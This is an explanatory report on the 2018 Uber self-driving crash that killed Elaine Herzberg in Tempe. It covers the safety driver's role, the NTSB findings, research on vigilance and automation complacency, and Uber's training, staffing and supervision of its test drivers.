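# The 2018 Uber self-driving crash in Tempe and the role of the human safety driver

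## The crash in outline and the job of a safety driver

On the evening of Sunday 18 March 2018, a test car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber, the ride-hailing company, had fitted with its own self-driving equipment. Rafaela Vasquez, aged 44, was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her as a safety driver, whose job is to watch the road and the automation and to take over when needed. She was looking down, away from the road, until about a second before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. Vasquez was unhurt. It was the first case on record of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Uber halted its road tests in every city the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state a week later.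 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Most of the detail in the public record comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents. It adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), twenty months after the crash. Uber ran the tests through its Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), a division created in 2015 mainly to develop an automated vehicle. Volvo had built the car with its own crash-avoidance systems, which switched off whenever Uber's equipment took control. Government responsibility was split between the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for vehicles across the country, and the states, which regulate how people operate vehicles on their roads. Arizona did this through its Department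 of Transportation. The Tempe police also investigated the crash and sent their findings to prosecutors.

### What Uber was testing

Uber's car used a developmental automated driving system, or ADS. Most of the industry uses the vocabulary of SAE International, an association of engineers. Its *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, defines an ADS as hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, even if only within set conditions. The driving task here means the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and noticing and responding to whatever is on the road.

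In Tempe, the system worked only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. The car that hit Herzberg was on one of these, an 11.2-mile loop through the city centre. Uber limited the cars to 45 mph and kept them off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, but let them run day and night. Within those limits, the NTSB found, the system did all the driving, including changing lanes, overtaking slow vehicles, turning, and stopping at lights and stop signs. It used eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar unit on the roof, which measures distance with laser light.

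"Developmental" means that Uber was still building the system and had to expect it to make mistakes, as with any unfinished product. But as the NTSB pointed out, developers test this one on public roads, among people who have not agreed to take part.

Driver assistance is different from self-driving, though the two are easy to confuse from the outside. An assistance system helps with steering, speed or braking, but a human remains the driver at all times and is responsible for spotting hazards and dealing with them. Examples include adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car in front, and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself to prevent or soften a collision. The Volvo had AEB as standard.

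SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), first issued in 2014, sorts all this into six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | What the automation does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | At most warns, or brakes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives, and does the rest |
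| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervises throughout and remains the driver |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Performs the whole driving task in set conditions | Takes over when the system prompts |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Performs the whole task in set conditions and reaches a safe state unaided if something fails | Nothing, while the system is on |
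| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Performs the whole task wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) does not count towards a car's automation level, because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role. Levels 0 to 2 cover driver assistance, and automated driving systems (ADS) start at Level 3.

The NTSB wrote that "the intent" of Uber's system was Level 4. SAE International assigns levels by the role that a design gives to the human and the machine, whatever either of them does in practice. For example, a driver who negligently stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver. In the same way, "Level 4" describes the product that Uber hoped to finish. A finished Level 4 car doesn't need a person to step in, but Uber's car in March 2018 did, because its designers had left the hardest emergencies to the person in the seat. Vasquez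 was therefore sitting in a car that handled most of its route like a Level 4 vehicle, but she had to supervise it much as a Level 2 driver would.

### What a safety driver does

"Safety driver" is the everyday name for a job that has several other names. The NTSB wrote "vehicle operator", and Uber switched to "mission specialist" after the crash. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) uses "in-vehicle fallback test driver" and does not cover tests of Level 1 and 2 features, where the human does part of the driving. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, offers "safety operator" as an alternative in its *AVSC Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver* (2019).

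Uber's procedures gave its safety drivers four things to do once the automation was on:

- watch the road and the behaviour of the system;
- keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal;
- take control in an emergency to avoid a collision;
- note anything unusual on a tablet mounted in the centre of the dashboard.

Taking control was physically easy. The safety driver could switch the automation off at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob beside the gear lever.

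Knowing when to take over was harder. For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. They describe the core of the work as judging in real time how risky the situation is, deciding whether the car can cope alone, and taking over before the danger arrives. The interviewees had worked with two kinds of system. Level 3 cars handed control back when they met something too difficult. Level 4 cars instead went into a safe state, such as pulling over, and left it to the human to step in. The safety driver of a Level 4 car therefore cannot wait for a request to take over.

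Uber's car did sound an alert before it left the mapped area and when a sensor or piece of software failed. One such alert came a little over 19 minutes before the impact, and the takeover was routine. According to the NTSB, Vasquez took the wheel three seconds after the alert sounded, logged the event on the tablet, and had the automation running again ten seconds after taking over.

The equipment reported no sensor or system failure at any point on the trip. The software detected an object ahead but misjudged what it was and where it was heading. That kind of error sets off no alarm because the system doesn't register it as a fault, although an alert did sound 0.2 seconds before impact. Such errors are the main reason for having a person in the car, and the person has to find them by watching the road. Uber also expected its safety drivers not to make an emergency takeover unless a collision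 was imminent, so they had to let the software make small mistakes but intervene before a serious one.

Ordinary driving is tiring, but it keeps a person occupied. Someone who looks away from the road for long will drift out of the lane, and the drift is a warning. A safety driver gets no such feedback, because the car stays in its lane whether or not she is watching. Her inattention can have no consequences for minutes, hours or, with luck, an entire career. For 19 minutes after Vasquez switched the automation back on, the tablet showed nothing that required her input. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person in her seat would then have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react in time to prevent the crash.

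### The owner of an assisted car and the passenger of a driverless one

On paper, Vasquez's instructions gave her much the same duty as the owner of a car with Level 2 assistance. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's plain-language guide, *Levels of Automation*, describes a driver who supervises the system whenever it is on and is ready to take control "with or without warning".

An owner, though, has bought a product that its maker considers fit for sale, uses it to get somewhere, and can switch it off on a road where it behaves badly. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews with 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, an assistance system that needs constant human supervision despite its name. The interviews began with questions about how often they turned it on and why they preferred it to driving themselves. Those questions would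 make little sense to Uber's safety drivers, whose job was to run the loop with the automation on.

A safety driver's employer chooses the route, the hours, the state of the software and the number of people in the car. It can also train her and check on her. Nobody does any of that for a private motorist using cruise control, which is one reason to expect more of a safety driver, and also a reason to consider the company's responsibility when she fails.

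Unlike a safety driver, a passenger in a driverless car has no part in the driving. An organisation checks that the vehicle is ready, engages the system and sends it out. Passengers and safety drivers sometimes share a vehicle. The eight studies in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026), with 144 participants in all, put passengers in an automated shuttle and a converted Audi in Germany. The software did all the driving, but German law still required a safety driver on board. A passenger could doze off without making the ride less safe, but the safety driver had to stay alert despite having just as little to do for most of the ride.

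### What the NTSB's findings are, and what they are not

The NTSB is an independent agency, established in 1967, that investigates aviation, marine, railway, road and pipeline accidents. It publishes its findings and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine companies or change rules. The regulators, companies and states that receive its recommendations may decline to follow them.

NTSB investigators work with "parties", outside organisations that contribute technical knowledge while the facts are being gathered. In the Tempe case the parties were Uber ATG, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation, so all of them had a stake in the outcome. They had no part in the conclusions, because under the agency's guidance on its procedures (NTSB, 2024) only the NTSB analyses the facts, and its board members vote on the result. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code also bars other federal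 agencies from taking part in that decision.

The main result is a statement of "probable cause", the board's judgement of why the accident happened, usually with a list of contributing factors. In the Tempe case, the board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor supervision of its safety drivers among the contributing factors.

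The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, so its statement of probable cause is not a verdict. Federal regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties", and federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident. Crime is also outside the agency's remit. Its *The Investigative Process* explains that the police or the FBI take the lead if a tragedy turns out to be a criminal act. The term causes some confusion because in American criminal law "probable cause" means sufficient grounds for a search or an arrest. Both senses occur in the Tempe report, where a police officer who examined Vasquez at the scene found no "probable cause" to have her blood tested.

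The report also puts its facts and its analysis in separate chapters, and they deserve different degrees of trust. The car's speed and the direction of Vasquez's gaze come from recordings. The board's conclusion that Uber had an "inadequate safety culture" is an opinion based on evidence, and a reader may accept every fact and still dispute it.

### The question the case poses

Discussions of the crash repeatedly use two terms from the psychology of monitoring. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than needed, typically because the system rarely fails. The vigilance decrement means that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them.

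We can't determine what Vasquez owed Herzberg from either term. Uber's rules forbade phones at the wheel, and a safety driver can leave her phone in her bag however dull the shift. But that removes only one distraction. Uber was also counting on someone with almost nothing to do to stay attentive on the same loop night after night, and a rule against phones can't ensure that. This leaves open what anyone can reasonably expect of a person paid to watch a machine that rarely fails.

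## What was known before 2018 about people watching automation

Research on how people watch for rare events began with radar in the Second World War. British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first results in 1948. By the time Uber began testing cars, anyone planning the safety driver's job could draw on nearly seventy years of experiments.

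### Mackworth's clock

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it made a double step, which the participant had to report. The participants came from the British forces. Some kept watch for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between.

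*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a 1993 National Academies book about tank crews and similar teams, reports that people's accuracy at detecting targets fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly. Later experimenters found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. The 19 uneventful minutes before the Tempe crash were therefore long enough for much of the decline to occur, even in a driver who wasn't distracted by a phone.

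Even a modest loss of 10 percent matters for a safety driver, who may face only one emergency in months of work, whereas an observer who misses one double step will catch many others. According to the chapter, people also miss more signals when the signals are rare, brief, or unpredictable in place or time (longer exposure helps up to about four seconds). They detect sounds better than sights. A pedestrian whom the software has misjudged is a rare and unpredictable sight, and the NTSB estimated that the driver in Tempe had only seconds to react.

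Mackworth also looked for remedies and found that a half-hour break restored performance completely. He had some participants wait for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. They then caught many more double steps, but the encouragement may not have been the reason. Mackworth told another group to be especially alert whenever an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, and they did no better than before. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, count the telephone call as an interruption that broke up the watch. They add that telling people how well they were doing also helped, while urging them to be attentive did not, so an employer who relies on a written instruction to stay alert is using one of the weaker methods available.

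Peter Hancock, who studies human factors (how people work with machines), has objected that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters impose a pointless watch on people, who then lose interest. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, accept that motivation matters and cite a study of mammogram readers whose ability to detect signs of cancer did not decline with time. But Mackworth's research began with radar crews who missed submarines in the field, even though they knew what a missed submarine could do to a convoy. Hancock's objection still makes it risky to apply the 10 percent figure to any particular job.

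### Automation that usually works

Mackworth's participants had no automation to rely on. Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist then at the Catholic University of America, studied what happens when a machine does the watching and a person checks the machine. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an experiment of the same design with 24 adults.

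Each participant had three tasks on one screen. They did two by hand, keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick and keeping two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off. Automation handled the third, watching four gauges and correcting any pointer that strayed. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the automation caught one, a red light came on and the fault disappeared within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the stray pointer and press a key.

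For one group of participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of every 16 faults (87.5 percent) for half of that group and 9 of 16 (56.25 percent) for the other half. For the second group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told all participants that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision, but also asked them to concentrate on the two manual tasks.

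In the first ten minutes, the groups did not differ significantly. After that, people with the changeable automation caught far more of its failures than people with the constant automation, whose detection rate stayed low. Once they had completed four ten-minute blocks, the changeable group caught more than 80 percent. The experimenters shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but still did not catch up with the others.

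In the 1993 paper, the lapse appeared only when people had something to do besides watch the gauges. When the gauges were their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation was consistent.

Even the better automation in these experiments failed twice every ten minutes, which makes it a poor model of a car that may go for hours without a dangerous error. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed once in a 30-minute session. They compared a simple monitoring task, a complex one, and the complex one alongside other work. In the simple task, and in the complex task with other work, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who had only the complex task did equally well early and late.

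One interpretation is that a complicated display keeps a person attentive by giving her enough to look at. A busy street might do the same for a safety driver, but a nearly empty one at ten at night probably does less.

The same laboratory also found a partial remedy. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants handle the gauges manually for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment, then automated them again. Afterwards, participants caught more of the automation's failures. This worked both when everyone took over on a fixed schedule and when only those who had been monitoring badly did. The nearest equivalent for a test fleet would be to have safety drivers drive manually for part of each shift.

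### Tired attention or attention that has moved elsewhere

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a common way of designing industrial control systems gives people a job they cannot do. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they could not automate, including checking that the automation works. Citing Mackworth's research, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm could do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator must also step in when things go wrong, using skills that have faded because the machine normally does the work, and better automation leaves even less chance to practice them.

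Psychologists still disagree about why attention lapses. One explanation is fatigue, in which the effort of watching closely for something rare uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Hemmerich and colleagues cite supporting experiments in which harder tasks produced a steeper decline in attention, and others in which lack of sleep made the decline worse.

The other explanation is that people learn where their attention is useful. In the opportunity-cost model that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, a person weighs the benefit of continuing a task against the benefit of doing something else, usually without being aware of it. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey applied a similar idea to automation in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They treated complacency as a way of dividing attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, people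 attend to the manual tasks, and more so when they have come to trust the automation. They found this effect in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about when people will miss a failure.

| | If attention tires | If people learn to look elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| When misses should increase | Late in a watch | After a long run without failures, even early in a shift |
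| Effect of a competing task | Tires the person sooner | Draws attention away at once |
| Effect of a more reliable machine | Little, if the watching is equally demanding | More misses |
| What should help most | Rest and shorter shifts | Seeing failures, feedback, less competing work |

The simulator results mostly favour learning as the explanation. Everyone spent the same time at the screen, so tiredness alone can't explain why people with changeable automation caught so many more failures. But people don't seem to have simply matched their attention to the failure rate. In the 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between people whose automation missed seven faults in ten minutes and those whose automation missed two. They hypothesised, drawing on the psychologist Ellen Langer, that people form a fixed opinion of a machine early on if it always behaves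 the same way, and then stop questioning it.

The better monitors also did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so any extra attention they gave the gauges did not measurably hurt their other work. The single-failure experiment does not resolve the question, because twenty minutes without a failure can both tire a person and lead her to expect none.

Research on vigilance without automation is similarly mixed. An observer may miss a signal because she can no longer tell it from the background, or because she has become more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Experimenters tell these causes apart by counting false alarms. If false alarms fall along with correct detections, reluctance is the more likely cause.

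Klein and Feltmate report that this reluctance often grows during a watch. They describe an analysis of 30 published studies that attributed much of the change to people expecting more signals than they get at first, and then adjusting. Researchers still disagree about how often perception itself gets worse. Observers may also stop looking at the display, which reduces both correct detections and false alarms and so resembles reluctance in the data. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case.

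An employer can make people even more reluctant to intervene. Uber barred safety drivers from emergency takeovers unless a collision was imminent, because engineers learn little from a test if the human keeps interrupting it. But the rule also discouraged drivers from intervening in doubtful cases, when people on a long watch already tend to hold back.

Looking away from a machine that hardly ever fails is reasonable when a missed failure does little harm, as in a simulator. A safety driver may be right that the car will probably get through the next ten minutes without her, but acting on that probability alone is a mistake when a missed failure could kill someone.

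The finding that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do was somewhat reassuring for a company. A safety driver has no fuel tanks to manage, and apart from the occasional note on the tablet, she can give the road her full attention. But people can still distract themselves, and a rule against phones won't stop them from daydreaming. Hemmerich and colleagues cite research in which people reported more thoughts unrelated to the task as time went on. The experiments that showed good monitoring also used half-hour sessions, with failures every few minutes.

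### The dispute over the word "complacency"

Some researchers doubted that "complacency" explained anything. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that the word relabels what it is supposed to explain. When an operator misses a failure, investigators conclude that she was complacent, and their evidence is that she missed it, so no observation could prove them wrong. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a miss alone does not show that an operator watched too little. Someone with several things to watch must look away from each of them some of the time, so even a perfect monitor will sometimes miss a failure.

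Parasuraman and Manzey responded by tightening the definition of complacency. They reserved the term for cases where a person supervising an automated system checks it less often than a stated standard requires and performs worse as a result. Researchers can measure the checking separately, for instance by tracking eye movements, so a claim of complacency can turn out to be false. This answers the charge of circularity, provided that people take the measurements. The definition doesn't settle what the standard should be, and an investigator who sets it after an accident will be tempted to choose whatever level of checking would have prevented that accident.

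In Vasquez's case, a camera recorded where she was looking, so the evidence that she wasn't watching does not depend on the car having hit someone. The NTSB later called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but people also look at their phones in cars with no automation, so automation may not be why she wasn't watching.

### Google's commuters

In the autumn of 2012, Google lent automated Lexus cars to employees from outside its self-driving car project, according to the project's monthly report for October 2015. The volunteers drove to the freeway themselves, then switched on the automation for that part of their commute. They had signed a promise to pay attention at all times and be ready to take over, and they knew that a camera was filming them. One of them still turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone.

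John Krafcik, the head of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, gave reporters further examples in October 2017. Video from the tests showed people putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping. He said people who had stopped following the road found it hard to take over because they no longer knew what was happening around them. Google gave up on a product that would hand control back to a person and set out to build cars that needed no human driver.

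Google's account has weaknesses as evidence. It gave anecdotes without saying how many volunteers behaved badly or for how long, and those anecdotes supported the product Google had decided to build. The volunteers were commuters with other things on their minds. Google kept using trained safety drivers in its own test cars, so it evidently did not conclude that nobody could monitor the automation.

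Still, some of the volunteers did not stay attentive, even though they had explicitly promised to and knew about the camera. A company that relied on similar measures had reason to check that they worked, by looking at the recordings or having the car raise an alarm when the driver looked away.

### The crash at Williston

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S on a highway near Williston, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 assistance system. A truck coming the other way turned left across his path. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph without braking, and Brown died.

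The NTSB adopted its report on the crash in September 2017, six months before Elaine Herzberg's death. According to the car's records, Brown used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and the system detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It showed him several warnings, and each time a brief touch on the wheel cleared the warning. The car had no camera facing him, so investigators could not establish where he was looking, but NHTSA, which ran its own inquiry, estimated that he could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds before the impact.

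NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a safety defect. The NTSB listed the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the system let Brown stay disengaged for long periods and use it in ways that Tesla had warned against. The board reasoned that because driving is mainly a visual task, a sensor that registers force on the steering wheel is a poor way to tell whether someone is paying attention.

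Brown was a private owner with no employer to supervise him, so the case is weak evidence about paid safety drivers. But the board's reasoning about the steering wheel applies equally to a test car. A safety driver can keep her hands near the wheel, as Uber's procedures required, and still look at something else.

The NTSB recommended that carmakers find better ways to detect whether a driver is engaged and to alert one who isn't. It sent the recommendation to six manufacturers that sold Level 2 systems in the United States, but not to Uber. One of the six was Volvo, which built the cars that Uber was converting.

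## How Uber ran its road tests in Tempe up to March 2018

By March 2018, Uber kept 40 of the converted Volvos at an operations centre in Tempe. The NTSB counted 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors there, or roughly one supervisor for every 16 drivers. The drivers ran the cars on public roads to collect data that Uber's engineers used to improve the software. Uber ATG as a whole had grown from 40 employees to more than 1,000 in about three years.

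The cars were out for most of the day and night. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, which covers how the company worked, lists ten teams, the earliest starting at 5 a.m. and the latest finishing at 3.30 a.m. Vasquez had asked for the shift from 4 p.m. to 2.30 a.m., Friday to Monday, which included a half-hour break and two ten-minute breaks. Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving. It required a break after four and a half hours at the wheel and recommended one every two and a half hours. Even a safety driver who took every recommended break could spend about two hours at the wheel without a break after the vigilance decrement is usually complete.

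The 11.2-mile loop was one of five test routes in the area. Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the automation on. The loop made up 18 percent of her driving hours. She had spent 234 hours at the wheel of test cars, 152 of them with the automation on.

Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the crash that killed Herzberg. In 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car, 25 times from behind and eight times along the side. In two others, pedestrians vandalised cars that had stopped. Uber's car hit something in only two cases. One car struck a bent post that stuck out into its lane, and in the other case a safety driver steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

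A count of crashes by which vehicle hit the other can't show whether the test cars braked in ways that the drivers behind them did not expect. It also leaves out every mistake that safety drivers corrected in time, which are the best evidence of how much Uber was relying on those drivers.

### Three weeks of training

Uber required safety drivers to be at least 21 and to have one to three years' driving experience, depending on their age. Applicants had an interview and took a written test on driving knowledge, and an outside firm checked them for criminal records. Uber accepted up to three minor traffic offences in three years. Vasquez had held a series of jobs in online content moderation and had driven part-time for Uber's ride service.

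Training took at least three weeks. Trainees spent three days in a classroom learning company policies and procedures, and two days getting used to driving the car manually. In the second week they practised on a closed course, where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, some jaywalking (crossing the road away from a crosswalk). They also learned how to operate the automation and what its limits were, and had to pass a written test and a driving test. In the third week an experienced safety driver coached them on public roads and decided whether they were ready. Vasquez trained in July 2017, partly in Tempe and partly in Pittsburgh, and passed everything.

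Uber had therefore taught Vasquez to look out for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, as Herzberg did. The exercise was realistic, since Vasquez and other safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the automation was driving. Uber had not designed its software to account for jaywalkers.

Uber required drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, both in training and on every automated drive afterwards. Uber said the posture was meant to keep drivers vigilant and to speed up a takeover. It saves time once the driver has seen a hazard, but holding your hands just off a wheel for hours is tiring, and drivers tend to stop following a rule like that unless somebody checks.

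The training also gave operators little practice at staying alert when nothing was happening. Trainees on a closed course know that something is about to happen, but an operator on the road might go weeks without a real emergency. Trainees used the dummies to practice what to do after spotting a pedestrian. To keep operators watching for one, Uber mostly relied on telling them to "stay vigilant".

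Two former safety drivers told CityLab (2018) that Uber rushed people into test conditions that neither they nor the technology were ready for. Two drivers out of several hundred is a small sample. The NTSB also ruled out inexperience and poor knowledge of the system as factors in Vasquez's crash, so more training of the same kind probably would not have helped her.

### From two people to one

When Vasquez joined, every test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and was ready to take over. The other, the "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path on the screen and noted anything the engineers might want to examine. The tagger also called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the base.

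In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs by installing the dashboard tablet and having the safety driver do the tagging herself. To keep this work light, Uber limited the tablet to notes that took one or two touches while the car was moving. After a takeover, the tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially dangerous situation and one for behaviour that was merely odd, and the driver pressed one if she could. Vasquez switched to working alone on 25 October.

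Uber told the NTSB that using one operator per car was an operational decision that allowed it to run more test cars, and that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person. The same staff could now crew up to twice as many cars. Wanting more cars on the road was reasonable from an engineering standpoint, since an unfinished system improves by meeting situations its designers did not foresee, and more cars will meet more of them. Uber may well have been right about the tagging, as the NTSB agreed that the tablet had simplified the task.

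Besides tagging, the person in the passenger seat provided another chance to notice a hazard and reminded the driver of her job, according to the NTSB. It is harder to look at a phone for long with a colleague beside you. Uber encouraged safety drivers to report colleagues who broke the rules, but once they worked alone, there was usually nobody else in the car to see violations. Uber also allowed the driver to look away from the road briefly to use the tablet.

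It is uncertain how much protection the second person gave. Taggers spent part of their time looking at a laptop, and from the passenger seat they could do little in an emergency except shout. Some people also broke the rules even with a companion in the car. The phone violations that Uber found in its own camera footage, described below, cover a period that began in April 2017, when the cars still carried two people. Uber's total isn't split by date, so it can't show whether phone use grew once people drove alone.

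Even so, Uber's reason for going from two people per car to one does not resolve the safety objection. More cars drive more miles, so they meet more of the rare situations in which only a human can prevent a crash, and each of those is somewhat more dangerous with only one person in the car. Uber could have kept two people in each car and either collected its data more slowly or hired more staff. According to Fortune (2018), summarising a New York Times investigation, Uber made the change despite safety concerns among some of its employees.

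### Rules without checks

Each test car had a camera pointing at the driver. Uber told the NTSB that managers looked at random samples of the video to see whether people were following the rules. Uber could not say how often, because it recorded a check only when it found a violation. It conceded that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that somebody had done something wrong.

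Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 safety drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine, although its written disciplinary policy set dismissal as the penalty for any physical use of a phone at the wheel. The policy placed such use in the most serious of three categories, together with alcohol and drugs.

The figure of 18 is hard to interpret without the number of checks. It would mean that phone use was nearly universal if managers had looked at 20 drivers, but rare if they had looked at thousands of shifts. Most checks followed a tip-off, so the true number of offenders was probably higher. Still, Uber knew by February 2018 that some of its safety drivers used their phones in moving test cars, despite the training, the threat of dismissal and the posters beside the drivers' lounge that read "It can wait. Cell phone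 usage is not allowed in the left seat".

Uber could have checked on its drivers more often without new equipment. The cars already had cameras, and a supervisor met the drivers for a 10 to 15 minute debriefing after each shift. With about 16 drivers each, a supervisor could have watched ten minutes of video of every driver in less than three hours a week. These reviews would not have caught every lapse, but the drivers would have known that supervisors were checking the video.

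The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched a video of Vasquez before the crash. Her disciplinary record was clean and no colleague had reported her. She received a bonus for the last quarter of 2017, which Uber awarded for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Because nobody had checked, we can't tell from her record whether her behaviour on 18 March was unusual or habitual.

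The NTSB also criticised Uber for putting the phone ban in a general policy booklet instead of having drivers sign it separately. Vasquez had already signed a statement that she had read the driver policies and would follow them, and she walked past the posters at work, so a second signature would probably have made little difference.

As with its phone ban, Uber seems to have written a drug-testing policy and then failed to enforce it. It modelled the policy on the federal rules for commercial drivers, which did not apply to a car of this weight. The policy called for tests before hiring, at random, on suspicion and after an accident. In practice, testing varied from site to site, and the only people tested before being hired had started by May 2017. Vasquez started in June, and Uber never tested her, even after the crash, when her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB found no sign that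 she was impaired, so the lack of testing did not contribute to Herzberg's death.

Uber had no formal policy on fatigue. An email of 7 February 2018 reminded supervisors that drivers who felt too tired could go home without being punished.

Nobody above the supervisors was responsible full-time for the safety of the road tests. Uber ATG had a technical team for system safety, but no operational safety division and no formal safety plan setting out who should assess which risks. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, doubled as safety manager, so the person responsible for keeping the cars running also had to decide when they should stop. For general guidance, employees had Uber's company-wide values, which included "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets."

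Uber admitted that it had no formal safety plan but said that its safety policies, procedures and engineering practices could together count as one, according to a copy of an article from The Verge on the site techyes (2019). No federal rule required a formal plan. Uber's argument has some merit because the company had hiring standards, a training course, limits on driving time, a phone ban and cameras, but these measures do not guarantee that a company knows whether its drivers are watching the road.

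### Warnings from inside the company

Wakabayashi (2018) reported in the New York Times article *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* that the cars had trouble in construction zones and next to tall vehicles such as big trucks. The article appeared five days after Herzberg's death and drew on about 100 pages of company documents and two people who knew the Arizona operation. Uber was struggling to meet its target there of 13 miles per "intervention", meaning that a human should have to take over no more than once every 13 miles on average. The Phoenix broadcaster 12 News repeated the newspaper's comparison with Waymo, whose cars had gone about 5,600 miles between interventions in California the year before.

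The two companies drove on different roads and may not have counted the same events. A cautious developer can also have a worse figure than a reckless one, as the NTSB has pointed out, because a system designed to give up control readily will do so more often. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 400 to one.

The 13-mile target was only a little longer than one lap of the Tempe loop. If Uber was missing it, its safety drivers were taking over quite often, so they were not watching a machine that rarely failed. Most of these takeovers were presumably for small things, while failures that could kill someone remained rare. Frequent small errors may keep a person alert, but in the simulator experiments a higher failure rate did not significantly improve monitoring.

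According to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*, the newspaper also reported that the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered shutting the programme down. He was due to visit Arizona in April. The team had an obvious motive to show progress, but that isn't evidence that the pressure led Uber to take the second person out of the cars.

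The most specific warning came from Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations. On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, he emailed Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and six other executives and lawyers. The Information, a technology news site, published the email that December. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because the safety driver or the technology had performed poorly. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes his complaint that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February".

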